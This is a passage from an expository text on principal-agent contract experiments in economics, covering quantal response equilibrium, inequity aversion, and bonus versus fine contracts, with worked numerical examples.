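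The most popular contract paid 70, half of the principal's return from two successes, and many principals explained that half was fair. In theory, paying 70 instead of 60 costs the principal 10 points, but it cost only 3.6 on average because 38 of 40 agents worked hard in the first period for 70, compared with 16 of 22 for 60. At 60, the agent is indifferent between the two effort levels in the first period, so part of the extra 10 points went toward making high effort more likely.

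Fairness does not explain every departure. About 15% of principals offered 25 or 30 points per success, which inequity aversion cannot justify. Nieken and Schmitz treated these offers as mistakes and estimated a quantal response model, in which players choose better options more often but not always. On their measure of fit, the model with selfish players covered about 45% of the distance between random choice and the best possible description of the data, and adding inequity aversion raised this to about 68%. The only clear sign of inequity aversion was a dislike of earning more than the other player.

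### Competition for contracts

Cabrales and colleagues tested whether contracts respond to bargaining power. In their game, effort was enforceable, but the principal did not know whether an agent had high or low ability. Principals chose one of six menus, numbered here from the most favourable to principals to the most favourable to agents. Each menu contained one option meant for each type of agent, and agents could reject the whole menu. Participants played 40 rounds with changing partners.

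| Market | Predicted menu | Share of offers that matched | Share if principals chose at random | Most common menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one principal, one agent | 3 | 30% | 17% | 4 (45%) |
| three agents per principal | 1 or 2 | 34% | 33% | 3 (54%) |
| two principals per agent | 6 | 47% | 17% | 6 (47%) |

Competition moved the offers in the predicted direction. When agents competed, 88% of the offers were among the three menus that favoured principals most, and when principals competed, 81% were among the two that favoured agents most. The exact predictions were much less successful, and with three agents per principal they were no better than chance.

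With one principal and one agent, the agents' behaviour made the predicted menu, menu 3, less profitable than menu 4. If every agent acted selfishly, menu 3 would earn the principal 442.5 points on average and menu 4 would earn 425. In practice they earned 334 and 392. Agents rejected menu 3 a quarter of the time and menu 4 a tenth of the time. Among high-ability agents who accepted menu 3, 42% chose the option meant for low-ability agents, lowering their own payoff by 10 points and the principal's by 215. Menu 4 also became more common as the rounds went on. Principals motivated by generosity would have offered it from the start, so experience with rejections better explains much of the shift.

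Part of menu 4's advantage came from the experimenters accidentally adding 20 points to what low-ability agents earned from it. These agents accepted menu 4 83% of the time and menu 3 61% of the time, and the gap might have been smaller without the extra points.

### Designs that favour the theory

In Keser and Willinger's game, selfishness and fairness lead to different contracts, because the theory gives the principal the entire surplus. With equal bargaining power, both lead to an equal split, so the theory's success in Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment does not show that the players were selfish. The two most common contracts, (7, 15) and (9, 15), also lie in Keser and Willinger's fair-offer area.

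Equal bargaining power also makes the problem easier. Under (9, 15), each player gets 11 points after high effort and a good result, and 5 after high effort and a bad one. A pair looking for equal payoffs could find this contract without calculating an average, and some players reasoned this way in their messages.

Ruling out losses removes another conflict. In Keser and Willinger's experiment, the predicted contract exposed the agent to a loss, so principals had to choose between motivating the agent and protecting the agent from loss. Hoppe and Schmitz ruled out contracts under which either player could lose points, and their parameters still allowed strong incentives. In Nieken and Schmitz's experiment, high effort always succeeded, so an agent who worked hard in both periods faced no risk. Both designs remove the conflict, though neither makes the incentive constraint easier to calculate.

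The most direct way to simplify the principal's task is to provide a short list of contracts, so that the principal compares finished contracts instead of designing one. Cabrales and colleagues limited principals to six menus partly because designing a contract from a continuous range would be complicated. A list that includes the optimum also makes it easier to choose the optimum by luck, and it prevents principals from being only slightly more generous. Principals can still offer good incentives without a short list. Anderhub and colleagues found many incentive-compatible contracts when principals could combine a wide range of fixed wages and shares.

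Comprehension checks make it less likely that participants have misread the rules, but they do not necessarily help anyone solve the game. Nieken and Schmitz asked participants, for example, what the principal earns after a success and which choice by the agent guarantees a success, but not which contracts make high effort worthwhile. Hoppe and Schmitz's participants also all had to answer comprehension questions, yet 11 of the 43 pairs that negotiated in silence over result-based pay signed a contract that gave the agent no reason to work hard.

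## Can random mistakes account for the offers?

People who understand the rules of a contract game can still choose badly, and a principal who knows this may not want to offer the equilibrium contract. Under the contract (0, 25) in Keser and Willinger's low-cost game, the agent is almost indifferent between refusing, shirking and working hard, so a mistake that barely hurts the agent can cost the principal a lot. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players choose better options more often but not always, and everyone allows for everyone else's mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced QRE in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* and fitted it to data from a variety of experiments.

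### Better options more often

The idea behind QRE comes from psychology. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace it to experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger. People rarely got it wrong when the difference was large, but their answers became more random as it shrank. QRE treats differences in expected payoffs the same way, so players make a mistake less often the more it would lower their expected payoff.

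The usual version is the logit model. A player with several options chooses option *i* with probability

P(*i*) = exp(λ*u*ᵢ) ÷ [exp(λ*u*₁) + exp(λ*u*₂) + … + exp(λ*u*ₙ)]

where *u*ᵢ is the expected payoff from option *i* and λ is the precision parameter. If λ is zero, every option is equally likely whatever it pays. As λ grows towards infinity, the player almost always picks the best option. Only differences in payoff matter, so adding 100 points to every option changes nothing.

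With two options and a precision of 0.5 per point, a player picks the better one 62% of the time if it is worth 1 point more, 92% if it is worth 5 points more, and 99% if it is worth 10 points more. Because precision is measured per point, the same behaviour would give a precision half as large if an experimenter doubled all the points and halved their value in euros.

An equilibrium also requires that beliefs match behaviour. Goeree and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In one experiment they discuss, two cooperators earned 8 each, two defectors earned 3.5 each, and a lone defector earned 10 while the cooperator got nothing. Suppose the precision is 0.4 and a player expects the other to cooperate half the time. Defecting then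 earns 2.75 more on average, and the formula implies that the player cooperates 25% of the time. A partner with the same precision and the same belief would also cooperate 25% of the time, so the expectation of 50% was wrong. Expecting 25% implies cooperating about 22% of the time, and expecting 22% implies 22%, so 22% is the equilibrium. Participants in the experiment cooperated 20% to 25% of the time, whereas the standard prediction is zero.

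The players in a contract game move one after the other. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, extended the model to such games by treating each decision as if a separate player made it. They call the result agent quantal response equilibrium, where "agent" means a player at one decision point, not the worker in a contract. Working backwards still solves the game. The worker moves last and doesn't have to predict anyone's choice. The principal expects each possible response with some probability, instead of expecting the best response for certain.

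### Noisy agents in the low-cost game

Suppose the agent in the low-cost game treats rejection, low effort and high effort as three options in one choice, with a precision of 0.5 per point. That value is only for illustration. Under (0, 25), the three options are worth 0, −0.5 and 0 points, so the terms in the formula are

exp(0) = 1, exp(−0.25) = 0.78 and exp(0) = 1

The weights on the agent's three choices add up to 2.78. The agent therefore rejects with probability 1 ÷ 2.78 = 36%, chooses low effort with probability 28% and works hard with probability 36%. The principal expects 62.5 points from low effort and 70 from high effort, so the expected payoff is 0.28 × 62.5 + 0.36 × 70, or about 43 points, compared with the 70 that standard theory predicts.

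| Payment after a gain of 50 / 100 | Agent rejects | Low effort | High effort | Principal expects from a noisy agent | Principal expects from an agent who makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 25 | 36% | 28% | 36% | 43 | 70 |
| 0 / 34 | 2% | 16% | 81% | 61 | 63 |
| 0 / 45 | under 1% | 4% | 96% | 54 | 54 |
| 0 / 51 | under 1% | 2% | 98% | 49 | 49 |
| 21 / 45 | under 1% | 48% | 52% | 46 | 50 |
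| 24 / 45 | under 1% | 59% | 41% | 44 | 40.5 |

Raising the larger payment from 25 to 34 costs the principal 7.2 points on average when the agent works hard, but it cuts the rejection rate from 36% to 2% and more than doubles the frequency of high effort. The principal's expected profit rises from 43 to 61 points. The most profitable contract in whole points is (0, 33), which earns about a hundredth of a point more than (0, 34).

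A selfish principal who faces fallible agents should pay more than the theory predicts. But the average contract Keser and Willinger observed, (24, 45), earns the principal only about 44 points, hardly more than (0, 25). Most of the shortfall comes from the payment after the low gain. Dropping the 24 and keeping the 45 would raise the principal's expected profit by about 10 points. A principal who wanted to be equally generous to a hard-working agent could offer (0, 51), which gives that agent the same 20.8 points on average and earns the principal 5 points more, because nearly every agent then works hard.

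This holds whatever precision is chosen. A principal who offers a positive payment after the low gain can lower it slightly and raise the other payment so that the average payout to the agents who sign stays the same. In this three-way logit model, the rejection rate does not change, but more of those who sign work hard. An agent who switches to high effort brings in 15 more points on average and receives 0.3 times the gap between the two payments in extra pay, so the principal gains as long as the gap is below 50. In (24, 45) the gap is 21. The principal would have a reason to stop lowering the payment after the low gain only if the agent cared about something other than average pay, such as avoiding a loss.

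| Agent's precision | Principal expects from (0, 25) | from (0, 34) | from (24, 45) | Best contract in whole points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 47 | 42 | (0, 39), worth 48 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 61 | 44 | (0, 33), worth 61 |
| 2 | 39 | 63 | 42 | (0, 28), worth 67 |

The noisier the agent, the more the principal should pay after the high gain. The right payment after the low gain is zero in every row.

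Treating the agent's decision as a single three-way choice affects the numbers. Two of the three options involve signing, so an agent who chose at random would sign two times out of three. In McKelvey and Palfrey's version for successive moves, the agent first decides whether to sign and then chooses effort, so a random agent signs half the time. With a precision of 0.5 at both steps, the principal expects about 32 points from the equilibrium contract (0, 25), 44 from the average observed offer (24, 45) and 60 from (0, 34). The equilibrium contract now yields less than the average observed offer, but (0, 34) still yields more than either.

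### Principals make mistakes too

So far we have assumed that the principal makes no mistakes. A full QRE lets the principal make errors too, which could explain some of the money paid after the low gain. The best payment there is zero and payments cannot be negative, so any error raises the payment.

Principals who chose completely at random would, on average, make offers close to the observed average. If each payment can be anything up to the whole gain, random choice gives an average of (25, 50), compared with the observed average of (24, 45). This is a good reason not to judge a model of mistakes by whether it matches the average contract.

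Random mistakes can explain why principals pay more than 25 after the high gain and why a few make strange offers, but not why so many made sure that the agent could not lose. Principals choosing at random would land in Keser and Willinger's fair-offer area about 15% of the time, but at least 82% of the low-cost offers fell inside it. Making the principal more precise does not explain this difference, because the most profitable contracts against noisy agents, those around (0, 33), lie outside the area. A principal with a precision of 0.5 would choose (0, 33) nearly 4,000 times as often as (24, 45). With a precision of 0.1, the ratio falls to about five, but offers would also scatter widely over contracts that few real principals chose.

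### Six treatments with the same equilibrium

The worked example assumes a value for the precision, but Erlei and Schenk-Mathes estimated it using data from their six-treatment experiment, in which early differences between the treatments faded with practice. According to their 2012 working paper, all six treatments had the same equilibrium, so standard theory predicts no differences between them.

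Even with practice, however, participants' behaviour was inconsistent with the equilibrium in every treatment and every period. Features of the treatments that should not matter to a calculating player may have influenced beginners. Experience may then have removed this influence but left a more stable tendency to depart from the prediction. QRE allows for such a tendency, since players who never become perfectly precise never reach the standard equilibrium.

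The logit model's predictions came much closer to what participants did than the standard prediction, and its choice probabilities showed patterns remarkably similar to the observed ones. In the 2012 version, Erlei and Schenk-Mathes also worked out which contract would earn the principal most if agents behaved as the logit model predicts. This contract was close to the most profitable one according to regressions, which estimate from the data how behaviour varies with the contract. The model was thus accurate enough to help a principal choose a good offer, which is a more demanding test than resembling the average offer.

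The 2017 version also added social preferences to the logit model, but this did not improve its fit. That counts against fairness as an explanation, but it conflicts with Nieken and Schmitz's finding that inequity aversion considerably improved the fit of their quantal response model. The experiments differed in many ways, though, and Nieken and Schmitz's short list of contracts included a popular even split of the return.

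Some principals in Erlei and Schenk-Mathes's experiment did not fit the logit model either. They seemed to choose focal values for the contract terms, meaning values that stand out, such as round numbers and even splits. The logit model cannot produce clusters at these values, because it gives almost equal probabilities to contracts with almost equal expected profits. In the worked example, a noisy principal would offer 33 and 34 about equally often after the high gain, with no special preference for 30 or 35. A principal who picks a round number may be saving effort, which is a form of bounded rationality, but is following a rule of thumb rather than making a random mistake.

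### A mechanism that needs players to make no mistakes

*Bounded Rationality as an Essential Ingredient of the Holdup Problem* (Erlei and Roß, 2014) tests how much mistakes can damage an arrangement that theory recommends. The holdup problem arises when one party must invest in a relationship before the terms are settled. Once the money is spent, the other party can demand a share of the gains, and anyone who expects this invests too little. Eric Maskin and others showed that a mechanism could solve the problem perfectly if everyone were fully rational.

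In Erlei and Roß's simplified version, a seller could spend 30 tokens to raise the product's value to the buyer from 50 to 100, and the buyer could spend 15 tokens to cut the seller's production cost from 30 to 10. Both investments were worth making, and together they added 25 tokens to the joint payoff. The buyer then reported the value and the seller reported the cost, and these two reports set the price. Either player could lie, but the other could challenge the report, with consequences in three steps:

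- The challenged player immediately paid the challenger 60 tokens.
- The challenged player then decided whether to trade at a preset price that should reveal the truth. For example, a buyer who valued the product at 100 would gain by paying 60 for it, and one who valued it at 50 would lose.
- If this decision agreed with the original report, the challenger had to pay 120 tokens to the experimenters.

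Selfish players who make no mistakes and reason backwards challenge only false reports. Lying is therefore unprofitable, so both players report truthfully and invest. The seller should end up with 125 tokens and the buyer with 120, including the 100 tokens each player received every period.

In the simpler comparison treatment, the two players bid for each other's firm, and only the winner could invest. The predicted joint payoff was 240 tokens instead of 245. Each treatment had 40 participants, who played ten periods and never met the same partner twice.

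The mechanism made economic performance worse. Excluding the show-up fee, participants earned an average of 14.28 euros with the mechanism and 17.74 euros in the simpler treatment without it. At 65 tokens per euro, that is about 93 tokens per period with the mechanism, where theory predicts an average of 122.5, and about 115 without it, where theory predicts 120. With the mechanism, participants averaged less than the 100 tokens they were given at the start of each period.

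A mistaken challenge costs the pair 120 tokens because neither player receives the fine, and this cancels the gains from almost five periods in which both players invest. The preset choices were simple, since participants only picked one of two actions at a time and never designed the mechanism. But they had to trust that the other player would reason correctly several steps ahead.

Erlei and Roß reproduced the main features of behaviour with the logit model and attributed the failure to bounded rationality. Resentment could also have contributed. Suppose a buyer falsely reports a value of 50 and the seller challenges. By refusing to trade, the buyer gives up 40 tokens but makes the seller's correct challenge look wrong, which costs the seller 120. An angry buyer might do this, although a selfish one would not. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect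 Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, found that a related mechanism also failed to produce truthful reports in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew what the good was worth.

Each player's payoff in the holdup game depended on reports and challenges, rather than on unobserved effort as in a hidden-action game. But the equilibrium contract (0, 25) has a similar weakness, because it also depends on the other player calculating correctly.

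### Can the model fit anything?

A theory that allows for mistakes risks being able to explain any behaviour. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that the general version of quantal response equilibrium (QRE) has this problem. In that version, each option's payoff gets a random error that averages zero, and the player picks whichever option looks best after the errors. For any pattern of behaviour in a single game, some choice of error distributions makes the model match it perfectly. This holds even if the errors must be independent of one another or must all have the same distribution, but not if both are required.

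In the low-cost game, the contract (0, 33) earns the principal about 60.6 points against noisy agents, and (24, 45) earns about 44.1. Suppose the principal values (0, 33) without error, while the error on (24, 45) adds 20 points nine times out of ten and subtracts 180 points one time out of ten, so it averages zero. Nine times out of ten, the principal then values (24, 45) at about 64.1 points and offers it. The model predicts the worse contract, but only because the errors were chosen to favour it.

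Goeree and colleagues give the standard reply that researchers almost never use such errors. Researchers usually assume that the errors for all options are independent draws from the same distribution, so no option has a built-in advantage. With two options, this assumption implies that people choose the worse one less than half the time. The errors in the example violate the assumption because only one of the two contracts has any error. The logit model is even more restrictive, with only one free parameter, the precision.

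How much the assumption of independent and identical errors rules out depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, it allows any cooperation rate below 50%, which Goeree and colleagues concede is not a strong restriction. The logit model can be much stricter when there are more options, because fixing λ determines the probability of every contract on the list. Haile and colleagues note that this can sharply limit the outcomes the model allows.

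Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proposed a middle course. They drop the explicit errors and require only that choices satisfy four conditions:

- Every option has some chance of being chosen.
- Small changes in expected payoffs produce small changes in behaviour.
- An option becomes more likely if its expected payoff rises and the others stay the same.
- Within a game, options with higher expected payoffs are chosen more often.

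The last condition can be tested directly on contract offers, because it implies that principals offer more profitable contracts more often. If agents behaved as in the worked example, Keser and Willinger's principals strongly violated it, because they mostly avoided contracts like (0, 33). But agents rarely received such contracts, and if they would have refused them far more often than the example assumes, (24, 45) may have been the more profitable offer.

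Using several treatments makes the test even harder if researchers estimate one precision for all of them, because they cannot adjust it to suit each one. Goeree and colleagues describe using a single estimate as the norm. Eleven years earlier, however, Haile and colleagues found that most studies of different treatments estimated a separate precision for each. They also cite a study by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey that rejected the hypothesis that a single error distribution fitted all treatments.

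Haile and colleagues suggest other tests, one of which suits contract experiments well. The experimenter lets principals choose from eight contracts, then removes two. Agents should respond to each remaining contract as before, so its expected profit does not change. If the errors attached to the remaining contracts also stay the same, QRE predicts that principals will choose each of them at least as often as before. The logit model also predicts that the ratios between these frequencies will stay constant. For example, if the even split were removed and all the principals who liked it moved to the nearest round number, the logit model would be wrong even though no remaining contract was chosen less often.

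### A measure or an explanation?

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) explains one part of the gap between theory and the observed contracts. An agent who is nearly indifferent will often choose the wrong action, so a principal who anticipates this should pay more than the minimum. The model derives this from payoffs alone, without assuming that the principal is kind or confused.

The precision parameter summarises how closely choices follow payoffs but doesn't explain why they fall short. According to Haile and colleagues, the errors can stand for mistakes in calculating an option's value, perhaps because processing information takes effort, or for things the player cares about that the model leaves out. For example, an agent who rejects (10, 35) gives up an expected 10 points, which lowers the estimated precision whether the agent was angry or miscalculated.

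In the centipede game, a model of random mistakes can attribute too much behavior to error. Two players take turns either to take the larger share of a growing sum or to pass, and standard theory predicts that the first player takes at once. Few people do, and McKelvey and Palfrey found in 1998 that mistakes could account for passing that had previously been explained by altruism. The *Erratum to quantal response equilibria for extensive form games* gives corrected estimates of precision, which is higher when players make fewer mistakes, of 1.70 in a four-move version and 0.61 in a six-move version. When a model with a second parameter was fitted to the same choices, the estimates rose to 3.31 and 1.33, so part of what the simpler model had counted as error was something else. The simpler model also predicted that about a quarter of first movers would take immediately, whereas 7% did in the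 short game and under 1% in the long one.

QRE is also an odd model of bounded rationality because it lets players make mistakes in their choices but requires their beliefs to be right on average. In the contract game, the principal has to know how often agents will reject or shirk under each of thousands of contracts, which is harder than working out that a selfish agent accepts (0, 25). Principals could learn some of this from experience, but only for contracts that they or others have tried.

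A stricter test of whether mistakes explain the offers would estimate the agents' precision from their effort and acceptance decisions alone, then use it to predict what principals offer. Erlei and Schenk-Mathes come close to this when they compare the logit model's best contract with the one from regressions, but their comparison concerns what principals should have offered rather than what they did offer.

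## Does fairness change which contract pays best?

An angry refusal of (10, 35) counts as a mistake in the logit model, but as a sensible choice in a model of social preferences, where the person refusing cares about more than their own points. Enough such refusals can change which contract earns the principal the most.

### What an unfair split costs

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a simple formula for inequity aversion in 1999. With two players, player *i* values a pair of payoffs at

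U*ᵢ* = *xᵢ* − α*ᵢ* max(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*, 0) − β*ᵢ* max(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*, 0)

where *xᵢ* is the player's own payoff and *xⱼ* is the other player's. The first parameter, α, is the loss the player feels for every point by which they trail the other, and β is the loss for every point by which they lead. The theory assumes that β is at least zero, below 1 and no larger than α. A selfish player has zero for both.

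Suppose an agent with an α of 0.5 receives the offer (10, 35) in Keser and Willinger's low-cost game. Under high effort the agent expects 10 points and the principal 60, so the contract is worth 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −15 to the agent. Low effort narrows the gap between their payoffs, but the contract is still worth −12. Refusing is worth 0, so the agent refuses. When two players divide a surplus, an agent refuses any share below α ÷ (1 + 2α), which is a quarter of the surplus if α is 0.5 and approaches half as α grows.

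The second parameter, β, explains why a principal might share voluntarily. Giving the agent one point lowers the principal's own payoff by one but narrows the gap between them by two, so a principal whose β is above 0.5 prefers an equal split.

A selfish principal may also offer more if some agents are averse to inequity. In the table below, 40% of agents have an α of 0.5 and the rest are selfish.

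| Payment after a gain of 50 / 100 | Selfish agent | Inequity-averse agent | Principal expects on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 25 | works hard | refuses | 42 |
| 10 / 35 | works hard | refuses | 36 |
| 20 / 44 | works hard | signs, chooses low effort | 47.7 |
| 12 / 44 | works hard | works hard | 52.4 |

The contract (12, 44) earns the principal as much as any contract in whole points, and it gives a hard-working agent an average of 17.6 points instead of zero. Three other contracts earn the principal the same amount, including (0, 47), under which an unlucky agent loses 20 points. As long as the agent always earns less than the principal, this formula depends only on average payoffs, so it explains higher pay but not the protection from losses that defines the fair-offer area.

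### Whose fairness?

Generous offers are consistent with three claims about fairness. The first is that agents care about it, so they refuse lopsided contracts or retaliate against them. The second is that principals care about it, so they choose to share the surplus. The third is that principals, like the one in the table, are selfish but expect agents to care about fairness.

We can tell a fair principal from a prudent one once the agent can no longer respond, because only the fair one still has a reason to give anything away.

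### Fines, trust and voluntary bonuses

In *Fairness and Contract Design* (2005, journal version 2007), Fehr, Klein and Schmidt ran an experiment in which the principal sometimes had this last move. Students in Munich played ten periods and met a new partner each time. The agent chose an effort level from 1 to 10, and each level was worth 10 tokens to the principal. Effort cost the agent nothing at level 1, 4 tokens at level 4, 10 at level 7 and 20 at level 10. The principal could not normally enforce an effort level but saw the agent's choice afterwards, so strictly speaking this was not hidden action.

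Principals could use three kinds of contract:

- An incentive contract set a wage, a required effort level and a fine of up to 13 tokens. The principal paid 10 tokens for a one-in-three chance of proving that the agent had fallen short.
- A trust contract paid a fixed wage and asked for effort in return.
- A bonus contract paid a fixed wage, asked for effort and announced a bonus. After seeing the effort, the principal could pay any bonus or none.

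The wage had to cover the cost of the effort requested, so an agent who did as asked could not lose tokens.

If principals and agents are both selfish, the incentive contract should earn the principal the most. The expected fine is 13 ÷ 3 = 4.33 tokens, enough to enforce effort level 4, which costs the agent 4, but not level 5, which costs 6. The principal pays a wage of 4 and earns 40 − 4 − 10 = 26. Under a trust contract, the agent chooses level 1 at any wage. The agent also chooses level 1 under a bonus contract, knowing that a selfish principal never pays the bonus. The principal therefore earns 10 from either of these contracts.

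In one treatment principals could choose only between the incentive and trust contracts, and in another they could choose any of the three.

| Contracts available | Contract | Share of offers | Principal's profit in selfish theory | Principal's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| incentive, trust | incentive | 69% | 26 | −0.9 |
| incentive, trust | trust | 31% | 10 | −2.4 |
| all three | bonus | 88% | 10 | 27 |
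| all three | incentive | 12% | 26 | −9 |
| all three | trust | 0% | 10 | none offered |

Without the bonus contract, principals moved towards the theory's prediction. The share of incentive contracts rose from just under half in the first period to over 80% in the last three. Trust contracts did badly because an extra 10 tokens of wage raised effort by only 0.4 of a level, worth 4 tokens. Agents chose the minimum effort in 37 of the 58 trust contracts they accepted.

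Incentive contracts did poorly on average, but those with enforceable demands did much better than the rest. In 79 of the 135, the principal demanded more effort than the fine could enforce, and these contracts lost 7.6 tokens on average. The other 56 earned an average of 8.6. Principals learned from this, and the enforceable share rose from 10% of incentive contracts in the first period to 64% in the last.

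Even enforceable contracts earned principals a third of the predicted 26 tokens. Principals paid more than they had to, agents refused 8 of the 29 enforceable contracts with wages below 10, and 12 of the 47 agents who accepted an enforceable contract still chose the minimum effort.

When principals could offer a bonus, average effort was 5.2 under bonus contracts, compared with 2 to 3 in most periods under incentive contracts. Agents earned 17.8 tokens under bonus contracts and 14.4 under incentive contracts. The base wage averaged about 15 tokens and the bonus 10.4. Each extra level of effort raised the bonus by about 2.9 tokens, so even a selfish agent who knew this would have chosen level 7, because level 8 costs another 3. The announced bonus had little relation to the bonus paid, as announcing 10 more tokens went with paying only 1.2 more.

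### How a fair minority changes the ranking

Fehr and colleagues explain these results with the inequity-aversion formula. They assume that 60% of people are selfish and 40% are fair-minded, with both α and β above 0.5. They took the 40% from Fehr and Schmidt's earlier work on other games instead of fitting it to the new data, which makes the comparison a better test of the formula. The main predictions hold for any share of fair-minded people between 33% and 60%.

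Under a trust contract, a fair agent chooses the effort that equalises the two payoffs, and a selfish agent chooses the minimum. One extra token of wage raises a fair agent's effort by at most 2/11 of a level. If 40% of agents are fair, average effort rises by at most about 0.07 of a level. That is worth about 0.7 tokens to the principal, who therefore loses money by offering the extra token.

In a bonus contract, the principal decides what bonus to pay after the agent has chosen an effort level. A fair principal pays a bonus that equalises payoffs, so around level 6 each extra level of effort raises the bonus by about 6 tokens. A selfish agent who expects a 40% chance of meeting a fair principal therefore expects to gain 2.4 tokens from an extra level that costs 2, and works up to level 7. Moving to level 8 would cost 3 tokens and return an expected 2.6. Fair agents choose only level 2,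 because if they worked hard and the principal paid nothing, they would suffer from both the lost tokens and the inequality.

Average effort should therefore be 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5. Selfish principals offer the same contract as fair ones, with a wage of 15, but don't pay the bonus. They earn 35 tokens on average. If they offered the theoretically optimal incentive contract, the fair agents would refuse it, and the expected profit would fall from 26 tokens to 0.6 × 26 = 15.6. A minority of fair people makes the bonus contract more profitable even for principals who never pay a bonus.

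The model also explains why the two contracts that rely on goodwill perform so differently. To get level 7 from a fair agent under a trust contract, the principal must pay 40 tokens in advance and loses most of them if the agent is selfish. Under a bonus contract, the agent goes first and risks only the 10 tokens that level 7 costs. In general, the party with less to lose should trust first.

The predicted effort of 5 and wage of 15 match the data closely, but the bonuses fit less well. In the model, a fair principal pays 25 tokens for effort level 7. Fehr and colleagues compare the observed average bonus of about 10 with 40% of 25, but that calculation applies only to agents who chose level 7. Fair agents choose level 2 and get no bonus, so the model's average bonus over all contracts is 6. The model also implies that 60% of principals pay nothing to an agent who works hard. Principals paid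 nothing in only 34 of the 162 bonus contracts in which the agent chose more than the minimum, although many of the others paid very little. These small bonuses suggest that people vary more than a two-type model allows.

### Do fines offend people?

Karakostas and colleagues raise another possible explanation, which is that a fine signals hostility or distrust and agents respond in kind. The bonus contract would then have done better because agents found the alternative insulting.

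The treatment without bonuses is evidence against a strong version of this explanation. Trust contracts contained no threat, yet they earned less than enforceable contracts with fines, and 35 of the 47 agents who accepted an enforceable contract met its terms.

The 12 who chose the minimum are harder to interpret. An agent who shirks when the principal demands level 4 loses a third of a token on average and costs the principal about 26, so an agent can take revenge at almost no cost. Low pay doesn't seem to be the reason, because shirking was about as common at wages from 10 to 20 (6 of 25 agents) as at wages below 10 (6 of 21). These agents may have resented the fine itself, or made a mistake that cost them almost nothing.

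Principals lost an average of 9 tokens on incentive contracts when they could also offer a bonus contract, compared with 0.9 when they couldn't. Part of the difference arose because only 5 of the 28 incentive contracts in the treatment with bonuses had enforceable demands. If enforceable and unenforceable contracts had each earned what they did in the other treatment, the 28 would have lost 4.7 tokens on average. The remaining difference of about 4 tokens could be due to chance, because there were so few contracts, or to agents resenting a fine more when the principal could have promised a bonus.

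Two earlier versions of the study include relevant experiments. In one, *Contracts, Fairness, and Incentives* (Fehr, Klein and Schmidt, 2004), principals could combine a fine with a bonus. This should have been the strongest contract, since a shirking agent would risk the fine and lose the bonus. Most principals still preferred the bonus alone, and those who added a fine tended to pay significantly lower bonuses. This does not show that agents felt insulted by the fine, because less generous principals may have been more likely to use fines.

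Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2001), in *Fairness, Incentives and Contractual Incompleteness*, also report an experiment in which the agent had several tasks and the alternative to the bonus was a piece rate, a payment for each unit of effort. The bonus contract was again more efficient and more profitable, even though a piece rate does not threaten the agent. The piece rate's weakness was instead that it rewarded only the task a contract could cover, which gave the agent a reason to neglect the others.

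Karakostas and colleagues replaced the fine with a share of revenue. Principals chose revenue sharing 75% of the time, a bonus contract 21% and a trust contract 4%. Average effort, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 16.2 under revenue sharing, 10.1 under bonus contracts and 4.9 under trust contracts. Removing the threat of a fine seems to have reversed the ranking of the contracts.

But the new contract was also much better at motivating effort. In the Munich experiment, the fine could enforce an effort level of at most 4 and cost 10 tokens to use, so selfish players could reach a surplus of only 26 tokens out of a possible 80. In the revenue-sharing experiment, a 27% share was enough to make full effort the agent's best choice, with no enforcement cost. Karakostas and colleagues acknowledge that revenue sharing differs from a bonus in the shape of the incentive and the risk it removes. Neither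 experiment isolates the effect of calling a payment a fine. To do that, an experimenter could offer some agents a wage of 17 with a possible fine of 13 and others a wage of 4 with an automatic reward of 13, using the same odds.

Both results fit a simpler rule. Contracts that rely on goodwill pay best when the enforceable alternative is weak, but not when enforceable pay can induce nearly full effort.

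### Fair principals or prudent ones?

Bonus payments are good evidence that some principals care about fairness or reciprocity. When a principal in Munich decided on the bonus, the agent had already worked, nobody else would learn of the decision, and the two would never meet again. A selfish principal would have paid nothing, but principals paid a bonus to 128 of the 162 agents who chose more than the minimum effort.

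The principals might have been following a habit from real workplaces, where firms protect their reputation by rewarding good work. Fehr and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with buyers and sellers. In ordinary life, sellers usually have more of a reputation to protect than buyers, so if habit explained the results, the change should have favoured trust contracts and weakened bonuses. Buyers offered bonus contracts 85% of the time and never offered a trust contract, and the link between effort and bonus did not differ significantly from the original experiment.

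Choosing the bonus contract in the first place is much weaker evidence, since selfish principals also profit from it.

The revenue-sharing offers are ambiguous too. Full effort produced 3,000 currency units and cost the agent 420, leaving a surplus of 2,580. If players are selfish, theory predicts that principals will offer agents 27% of revenue, which gives agents 15% of the surplus. No principal offered exactly 27%, and the average offer was 38%. When principals could freely choose the contract in a single round, agents under revenue sharing received 39% of the gains. Karakostas and colleagues report a more equal split of 53 to 47 because they count the 3,000 units that each player received at the start of the round.

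The extra generosity probably cost principals more than it earned them. Raising the agent's share from 27% to 38% costs the principal about 260 units at the typical revenue of 2,400. Karakostas and colleagues estimate that it also raises effort by nearly one level, which is worth about 80 units to the principal. Agents rejected about 7% of all revenue-sharing offers, so preventing every rejection would have added perhaps another 90. Principals may have offered more out of fairness, or they may have overestimated how strongly agents would react.

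In Cabrales and Charness's team experiment, principals behaved much more prudently. If either of the two agents refused the menu, all three players received a small fixed payment of 500 units in one treatment and 250 in the other. Every menu offered both types of agent more than that, so selfish agents should never have refused. When principals offered the menu that standard theory predicts, at least one agent refused it 68% of the time if refusal paid 500 and 40% of the time if it paid 250. No agent refused the most generous menu.

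Agents' own preferences explain at least some of the refusals. Agents might have refused early offers to influence later ones, since the same people could meet again, but refusals did not become rarer towards the end. In the last round, when refusing could no longer affect later offers, seven principals tried the predicted menu again. All six low-ability agents who received it refused, as did two of the eight high-ability agents.

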